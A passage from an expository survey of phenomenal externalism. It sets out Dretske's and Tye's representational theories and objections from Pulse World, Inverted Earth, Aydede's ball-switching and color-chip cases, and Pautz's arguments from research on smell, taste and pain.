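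Dretske's question assumes that people learn a fact by being aware of some object that reveals it. We learn about beer this way, but perhaps not about our own pain. Charles Siewert suggests that being aware of things itself justifies someone in believing that she is aware of them, and Chalmers agrees. Dretske objected that neither explains how this works. Siewert's suggestion is still at least as plausible as Dretske's suspicion, at the end of the paper, that our confidence comes from confusing awareness with what we are aware of.

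Dretske's theory of experience makes the question more pressing, though the question doesn't depend on it. A woman who wonders whether she is conscious could have an exact duplicate that formed by chance a minute ago, and on Dretske's theory the duplicate would not be conscious. Her history distinguishes her from the duplicate, but she can't discover that history by introspection. An externalist can reply, as in the case of the painted barn fronts, that she knows she is conscious even though she can't rule out being such a duplicate. But most people think they are more certain of their own pain than any driver is that a building is a barn.

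### Tye and Lycan on what experiences track

In the 1990s Michael Tye defended a version of the representational theory that doesn't mention history. On his account, an experience represents red if, in good conditions, red things would cause it and it wouldn't occur without them. A woman in a fog or under a colored lamp may not be in good conditions, so her experience can misrepresent what she sees.

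Swampman seems to have experiences on this theory. His eyes and brain would respond to tomatoes as Davidson's do, so he can see red as soon as he opens his eyes. The theory is still a form of phenomenal externalism, because duplicates in different environments have different experiences if their shared brain state would track a different color in each. Inverted Earth cases, which critics have used against both Dretske and Tye, are examples of this.

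Tye's theory, like Schroeder's and Nanay's theories of content, makes it hard to specify which conditions are good for a being that nothing designed. If we choose the conditions in which Swampman's eyes work as human eyes should, we seem to rely on human history. If any conditions count as good, Swampman makes no error when a lamp makes white paper look red to him. By 2012 Tye had adopted a historical theory similar to Dretske's, on which Swampman again has no experiences.

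Lycan agrees with Dretske and Tye that what an experience is like depends on which external properties it represents. He differs from Dretske about what makes a state conscious, since Dretske thought a creature could have conscious experiences without any inner sense. Tye called rejecting the internalist intuition "deeply counterintuitive", but Lycan (2001), in *The case for phenomenal externalism*, held that appealing to this intuition begs the question. John Hawthorne replied that Lycan was misusing the phrase "begs the question". Hawthorne seems right, since an argument isn't circular merely because its opponents reject a premise. But Lycan can still ask why anyone should accept the premise if its main support is that it seems true.

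### Fisher's argument from Pulse World

Tye also wrote that the supervenience of experience on what is inside us is "no more than a dogma". Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, quotes this and tries to refute the dogma without assuming any theory of representation. His case is that of the pulselings, whose brains need regular pulses of radiation to work, and he meant it to apply to experiences, moods and rationality as well as to content:

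1. Paula, a pulseling, is driving a car. She is giddy with excitement and enjoys the wind in her tentacles. Edna, a human, is playing the saxophone nervously and worries that it will squeak.
2. What each of them says and does, and what has happened to her, is excellent evidence that she has these experiences.
3. For a moment between two pulses, their brains are exactly alike.
4. So two people can differ in every mental respect while nothing in their heads differs.

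To show that the case is possible, Fisher considers a single neuron that fires only when two others stimulate it. A pulse that added stimulation would let it fire when only one of them stimulated it. If every neuron received suitable pulses, one brain could control two quite different bodies. Such pulses may violate the laws of nature, but XYZ may too.

An internalist could say that the pulses disrupt Paula's brain and that she isn't really thinking. Fisher answers that human brains need outside help too, such as oxygen-rich blood. For all we know, our sun emits pulses that we need in order to think, and discovering them wouldn't show that nobody had ever felt anything.

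So far the difference between Edna and Paula could be due to the pulses about to arrive. To show that it comes from the past, Fisher adds a principle of "mental inertia", on which moving a brain doesn't significantly change its mental states until the move affects what happens inside it. Suppose someone puts both brains into matching vats in matching surroundings between two pulses. By the principle, Edna is still nervous and Paula is still giddy. Their brains and surroundings are now alike, so only their pasts can explain the difference. This is also a problem for Chalmers's dispositional internalism, because in matching vats the two brains will tend to go through the same states next.

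Fisher concedes he hasn't proved the principle, though he thinks people are more strongly committed to it than to internalism. His argument also requires much less history than Dretske's, since he says a fraction of a second is enough to distinguish Edna from Paula in the original case. Swampman would have that much history almost as soon as he formed, so Fisher's case doesn't show that experience needs an evolutionary history.

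One weakness of the example is that, with a hundred pulses a second, the brains match for less than a hundredth of a second, and an experience may take longer than that. *Something Mental Is Just in the Head*, a reply to Fisher, argues that internalists should compare what happens in two heads over time. Edna and Paula don't match over time, so on that view they would not be a counterexample to internalism.

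The reply then describes a stranger planet, where the laws of nature let Super Paula have exactly the same inner states as Edna all her life, even though Super Paula drives cars and Edna plays the saxophone. It concludes that both have saxophone-like experiences and that Super Paula never really sees the road. Its evidence is that the visual part of the brain contains a map of the visual field, so a saxophone produces a saxophone-shaped pattern of activity there. But nobody looks at this pattern, and its shape alone doesn't determine how anything looks to Super Paula. She steers around obstacles and finds her exit, which is the sort of evidence that normally convinces us that a driver can see the road.

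## Objections to externalism about experience

Philosophers since John Locke have wondered whether violets might look to one person the way marigolds look to another, although both call violets "blue". In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) instead imagined a person whose inner states stay the same while the colors around her change.

### Inverted Earth

Inverted Earth is a planet like ours, except that complementary colors have traded places. Its fire hydrants are green, its lawns are red and its sky is yellow. The inhabitants seem to speak English, but their color words are swapped too, so "blue" means yellow and "red" means green. One night, scientists drug a woman on Earth and put lenses in her eyes that turn every color into its complement. They change the color of her skin so that it will look normal to her, and take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces a counterpart who has led a matching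 life. When she wakes up, the lenses cancel out the swapped colors, so she notices no difference. The sky looks blue to her, and the neighbors call it "blue".

At first she is wrong about the sky, because she still means blue by "blue". Block argued that this would change with time. If she had met a double of Margaret Thatcher there and thought "that's Thatcher", she would have been mistaken, but after years of seeing only the double, her thought would be about the double. Similarly, if she arrived at fifteen, then fifty years later she would mean yellow by "blue", as her neighbors do. Block thought that what her experiences represent would change too:

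1. When she arrives, her experience of the sky represents it as blue.
2. Fifty years later, her experience of the sky represents it as yellow.
3. What it is like for her to look at the sky has not changed.
4. So what an experience is like does not consist in what it represents.

The evidence for the third premise is that she never notices a change. This is better evidence about experience than about thought. Many people accept that Oscar's thoughts could shift from being about water to being about twater without his noticing, but far fewer will accept that the sky could go from looking blue to looking yellow without anyone noticing.

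The color swap would not work perfectly on human beings. Lalor (1999) says in *Intentionality and Qualia* that people can distinguish 31 steps of hue between red and blue but only 18 between yellow and green, so swapping complementary colors can't match the hues one to one. Block replied that there could be creatures much like us without this asymmetry, and that a theory of experience should apply to them too.

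Bartlett points out in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that Gilbert Harman had invented Inverted Earth in 1982 to support the opposite conclusion. Harman thought that the sky there would look orange to someone who had fully adapted to inverting lenses, even though her brain would be in the same state as ours is when we see a blue sky.

### Why the case is harder for Tye than for Dretske

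On Tye's original theory, an experience represents the color it would track in good conditions. If life on Inverted Earth eventually counts as good conditions for the traveler, the experience that once tracked blue now tracks yellow. Tye would then have to agree with Harman that the sky comes to look yellow to her, and explain why she doesn't notice the change.

Tye and Lycan suggested that her memories would change along with her experiences, so she would wrongly remember the sky on Earth as yellow. Lycan added that the change might be too gradual to notice. Tye pointed out that people reconstruct remembered images instead of retrieving them like photographs, so her new color concepts might distort her remembered images.

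Bartlett objects that these replies explain why she would miss a change but give no reason to think one would occur. He also imagines a traveler named Kay, whose surgically improved vision lets her detect even very slow changes. If Kay said that tomatoes had begun to look different, something in her brain must have changed to make her say it. An internalist could then use that change to explain the new look, without mentioning what the experience represents. Bartlett goes too far in demanding that the Inverted Earth case itself provide evidence for Tye's theory, since the theory could be well supported on other grounds. But he is right that Tye and Lycan only defended the theory against the case.

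Tye himself found a further difficulty. The traveler's inner state could hardly switch instantly from tracking blue to tracking yellow, and he could not say how the sky would look to her during the change. By 2000 he favored a theory that combined tracking with evolutionary history. Under that theory, the sky would keep looking blue to her.

*On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth* (2018) rejects the second premise. A newcomer to Twin Earth can see the local liquid, but a newcomer to Inverted Earth wears lenses that prevent her from seeing the local colors. The paper argues that time alone is unlikely to change this. The reply is sensible, and Tye could have made it by denying that conditions are ever good for someone wearing such lenses.

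Dretske can reject the second premise more easily. On his theory, a sensory state gets its function from the evolution of the species, and one woman's move to another planet doesn't change that. The sky looks blue to her for the rest of her life, and she misperceives it all that time. Her word "blue" may still come to mean yellow, since Dretske thought that learning gives thoughts their content. She would then be right when she said "the sky is blue", although she had never seen its color correctly. This combination is strange, but it is a reasonable description of someone with color-inverting lenses in her eyes.

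Lalor, who is also an externalist, finds Dretske's view too rigid. He asks why a state that detects green could not become one that detects red as its owner adapts. If recent selection can change a trait's function, as some teleosemanticists think, then Dretske could allow such a change in the traveler's distant descendants, but he would still deny that it could happen to her.

Pautz describes another Inverted Earth that does apply to Dretske's theory. There, a species exactly like ours evolved under a yellow sky, but strange lighting has always made yellow things give off the light that blue things give off here. When Harold looks at the sky on Earth and his twin looks at the sky there, the two are intrinsic duplicates. But the brain state they share has the function of tracking blue in Harold and yellow in his twin. The theories then disagree as follows:

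| | How the sky looks to Block's traveler after fifty years | How the sky looks to Harold's twin |
|---|---|---|
| Tye's original theory, if local conditions count as good | Yellow | Yellow |
| Dretske's theory | Blue, which is a mistake | Yellow |
| Internalism | The way it looked to her on Earth | The way it looks to Harold on Earth |

The version of Inverted Earth that applies to Dretske has little evidence behind it. Harold's twin has never changed planets, so there is no change that he has failed to notice. The only objection left is the intuition that duplicates must feel alike, which Dretske knowingly rejected. Even Pautz, an internalist, thinks that such intuitions can't establish internalism. The version with better evidence doesn't apply to Dretske.

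### A switch between seeing and hallucinating

Aydede (2025), in *What Constitutes Phenomenal Character?*, uses a case in which the subject's brain activity stays the same and the world in front of her keeps changing. Sam looks at a blue ball called Tom for five seconds. God then removes Tom and takes over the stimulation of her brain so smoothly that she goes on seeming to see a blue ball. After five more seconds, God puts an identical ball called Bill in the same place. Five seconds later, God removes Bill as well, and after another five seconds puts Tom back for the last five. Sam thinks that she has been looking at a single ball the whole time. The argument is roughly this:

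1. What Sam's experience is like stays the same for all twenty-five seconds.
2. During that time she sees Tom's blueness for ten seconds and Bill's for five, and for the other ten there is no blue ball to see.
3. So neither ball's blueness is part of what her experience is like. It only causes the experience.
4. If the blueness of particular things is never part of what an experience is like, then the general property of being blue isn't either.
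5. So the color blue is not part of what her experience is like.

Naive realists can reject the first premise. They hold that when someone sees a ball, the ball itself is part of her experience, so Sam's hallucinations must differ in character from her perceptions even though she can't tell them apart. Dretske and Tye can't give this reply, because they think a hallucination can have the same character as a perception.

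Externalists can reject the fourth premise instead. According to Dretske, Sam's experience has its character because her brain state has the function of indicating blue, and it keeps this function when nothing blue is nearby. Her brain activity and ancestry stay the same throughout, so his theory predicts that the ball will look the same. The switch therefore doesn't count against his theory unless the fourth premise is true.

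Aydede finds it almost unintelligible that a general property could be part of an experience occurring here and now if no instance of the property is part of it. He allows that Sam's brain state may have its function because of her ancestors' encounters with blue things. But those encounters are linked to her state only causally, and he thinks such a link is too weak to make the color part of her experience.

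Dretske doesn't need the color to be literally part of the experience. A woman's medal may be a medal for bravery because of what she did forty years ago, even though her deed isn't part of the medal. If the character of an experience depends on history in a similar way, the fourth premise doesn't threaten externalism. But Dretske can't take literally his own claim that the quality of Sam's experience is just the color blue.

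Aydede also imagines the first person in history to see something purplish blue. That color has never caused her brain state before, so it seems the state can't have acquired the function of indicating it. But the representationalists Alex Byrne and David Hilbert think that color vision evolved as a whole, and that natural selection may have given us the ability to represent shades our ancestors never saw. Millikan's rule for bee dances likewise covers dances that no bee has performed before.

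### Two lineages and one color chip

Aydede has a stronger argument, which starts from differences between actual people. Vision scientists call a green "unique" if it is neither bluish nor yellowish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, in an experiment published in 1968, fifty people with normal color vision picked out unique green in single-wavelength light. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometers, and light 15 nanometers from someone's unique green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. People also disagree about unique blue. Aydede estimates that, on a standard circle of forty colored chips, the choices of people with normal vision would span about seven neighboring chips.

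Now suppose that three women look at the same blue chip. Sam says that it looks unique blue. Kim says that it looks slightly purplish, because a small fault in her eyes shifts all her responses to color. Dretske can say that Kim misperceives the chip, since her eyes are not working as natural selection designed them to. The third woman, Eve, is like Kim inside, but her ancestors were a separate group in which natural selection favored the shifted responses. On Dretske's theory, Eve sees the chip correctly:

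1. Sam's experience and Eve's both represent the chip's color correctly.
2. If what an experience is like consists in the color it represents, the chip looks the same to both of them.
3. Eve's brain is in the same state as Kim's, and she gives the same reports, so the chip looks slightly purplish to her.
4. The chip doesn't look purplish to Sam.
5. So what an experience is like does not consist in the color it represents.

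An externalist who denies that Eve's ancestors could have evolved in this way would have to show that it is impossible, not merely that it never happened. Aydede sees no way to show this.

Byrne and Hilbert suggest that the chip has more than one color. On their view, a color is a set of ways of reflecting light, and these sets overlap, so one surface can be both unique blue and purplish blue. Sam and Eve would then both be right, but about different colors. Aydede finds this intolerable, because people's choices of unique blue and unique green vary so much that some chips would have to be both. He adds that the view makes our color vision look very poor, since each of us would fail to see most of the colors in front of us. Someone who sees this chip as purplish blue, for example, would miss its unique blue despite being able to see unique blue on other chips.

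Dretske could reply, as he did to internalists who appeal to what people say, that Eve's word "purplish" may not mean what Sam's does. This reply is less convincing here because Eve finds a trace of red in the chip and would place it between a pure blue and a red when sorting chips, while Sam finds no red in it. The difference seems to be in how each woman experiences the color's relation to other colors, and Eve's brain explains that much better than her history does.

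The argument assumes that people whose color responses are shifted still have much the same color system deeper in the brain. Aydede cites considerable research supporting this, but he concedes that neuroscientists are very far from knowing the details.

### Smell, taste and pain

Pautz (2014), in *The real trouble with phenomenal externalism*, argues that science provides a better case against externalism than imaginary planets do. In a later exchange, Pautz (2014), in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, adds that brains in vats, inverted spectra and even actual differences between perceivers don't refute externalism easily, because the intuitions about them are controversial. He thinks the real problem is that externalism conflicts with decades of research in neuroscience and in psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with the stimuli that cause them. The argument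 goes roughly as follows:

1. How alike two smells or tastes seem, and how strong a pain feels, often don't match the physical properties that the senses respond to.
2. They match activity in the brain much better.
3. So if two species had evolved to track the same properties but their brains responded to them differently, their experiences would probably differ.
4. According to tracking theories like Dretske's and Tye's, their experiences would be the same.
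5. So tracking theories are probably false.

Smell illustrates the first two premises. The molecule carvone has two mirror-image forms, one of which smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Researchers have scanned people's brains while they smelled different odors, and asked them how alike the odors were. Odors that people rated as more alike produced more similar patterns of activity in the back part of the piriform cortex, a region that processes smell. The researchers didn't find this in the front part.

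Many chemically unrelated substances taste bitter. Researchers have recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people tasting salty, sweet, sour and bitter solutions, and a computer program could identify from the recordings which of the four a person had just tasted. Pairs of tastes that people found harder to tell apart were also harder for the program to distinguish.

Pain shows the mismatch between stimulus and sensation most clearly. The psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to the strength of their sensations, and found that felt strength often follows a power law, where *I* is the physical intensity of the stimulus and *k* and *n* are constants:

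- felt strength = *k* × *Iⁿ*

For electric current through the fingers, he put *n* at about 3.5. Doubling the current therefore multiplies the felt strength by 2³·⁵, or about 11. For the brightness of a patch of light seen in the dark, *n* was about 0.33, so doubling the light makes it look only about a quarter brighter. When researchers apply painful heat to people in a brain scanner, activity in several brain areas increases with the pain people report.

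These results come from human beings, so drawing conclusions about how tracking theories apply to other creatures takes a further step. Suppose two species come across the same berries, which poison one species and nourish the other. Both have taste receptors that evolved to detect the same chemical in the berries, but their brains respond to it in opposite ways. The first species spits the berries out, while the second looks for more. A theory on which taste consists in the chemical property that the receptors evolved to detect implies that the berries taste the same to both species, which is hard to believe.

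This argument doesn't assume that duplicates must feel alike, so an externalist can't dismiss it by rejecting that intuition. The two species have different brains, and we conclude that their experiences differ for the same sort of reason that we conclude that people who react differently to food have different experiences of it. The argument's weakest point is its third premise, because nobody has compared two species that track exactly the same property with different brain states. In the experiments, the brain's responses and the stimuli both varied within one species.

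### Whether experiences track something more complex

David Hilbert and Colin Klein defended phenomenal externalism against Pautz in the same volume. One defense is that smells and tastes are more complicated than the properties in a chemistry textbook. Human noses have about 400 kinds of working receptor, and two molecules might smell alike because they activate many of the same ones. The two molecules would then share a real property, even if chemists have no use for it. We can find some property like this for any regular response of the brain by grouping together all the stimuli that produce the response.

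But if we define the property this way, by collecting whatever produces a given response in the brain, it is bound to fit the brain's responses, and it no longer explains why the experience is as it is. An externalist would need to show that animals evolved to track the complicated property for some reason of their own. She can do this for the berries, because the first species' response has the function of keeping the animals away from poison, and the second's has the function of leading them to food. On Millikan's account, the two states therefore represent different things, and an externalist who applied that account to experience could say that this is why the berries taste different. This is harder to say on Dretske's theory, which takes content from what a state has the function of indicating. The reply also doesn't help much with spearmint and caraway, since telling them apart made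 no obvious difference to our ancestors' survival.

Another reply is that experiences represent properties that depend on the perceiver's own responses. Sydney Shoemaker held that a tomato has an "appearance property" as well as a color. On one version of his view, this property is a disposition to cause a certain kind of experience in certain perceivers. Two people might then both see that a tomato is red while their experiences represent different appearance properties, both of which the tomato has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a related view with motion. A tomato on a moving train is at rest relative to a passenger and moving relative to someone on the platform, so both can see its motion correctly even though it looks different to them. Similarly, the chip in front of Sam and Eve might be unique blue relative to Sam and purplish relative to Eve.

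This handles the case of Sam and Eve well, and it can handle the berries too. But it gives up much of what Dretske wanted, which was to explain what an experience is like by the property it represents. If that property is a disposition to cause experiences of that very kind, the explanation is circular. An externalist could avoid the circle by defining the property in terms of brain responses, so that the chip is purplish relative to Eve because it puts her brain into a certain state. Then what the experience is like depends mainly on the brain state, which is close to what Pautz was arguing for.

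An externalist could also hold that history determines whether someone has experiences at all, while the brain determines *which* ones she has. Aydede, for example, suggests that a sensory system may produce experiences only if it has the function of carrying information about the world, although how things look depends on how the brain is organized. He regards this as a form of internalism. But if functions come from natural selection, as Dretske thought, the view implies that Swampman has no experiences while Davidson, with exactly the same brain, sees a green tree. By the usual definition, that is still phenomenal externalism. None of the experiments on smell, taste or pain could rule it out, because all the participants had sensory systems that evolved by natural selection.
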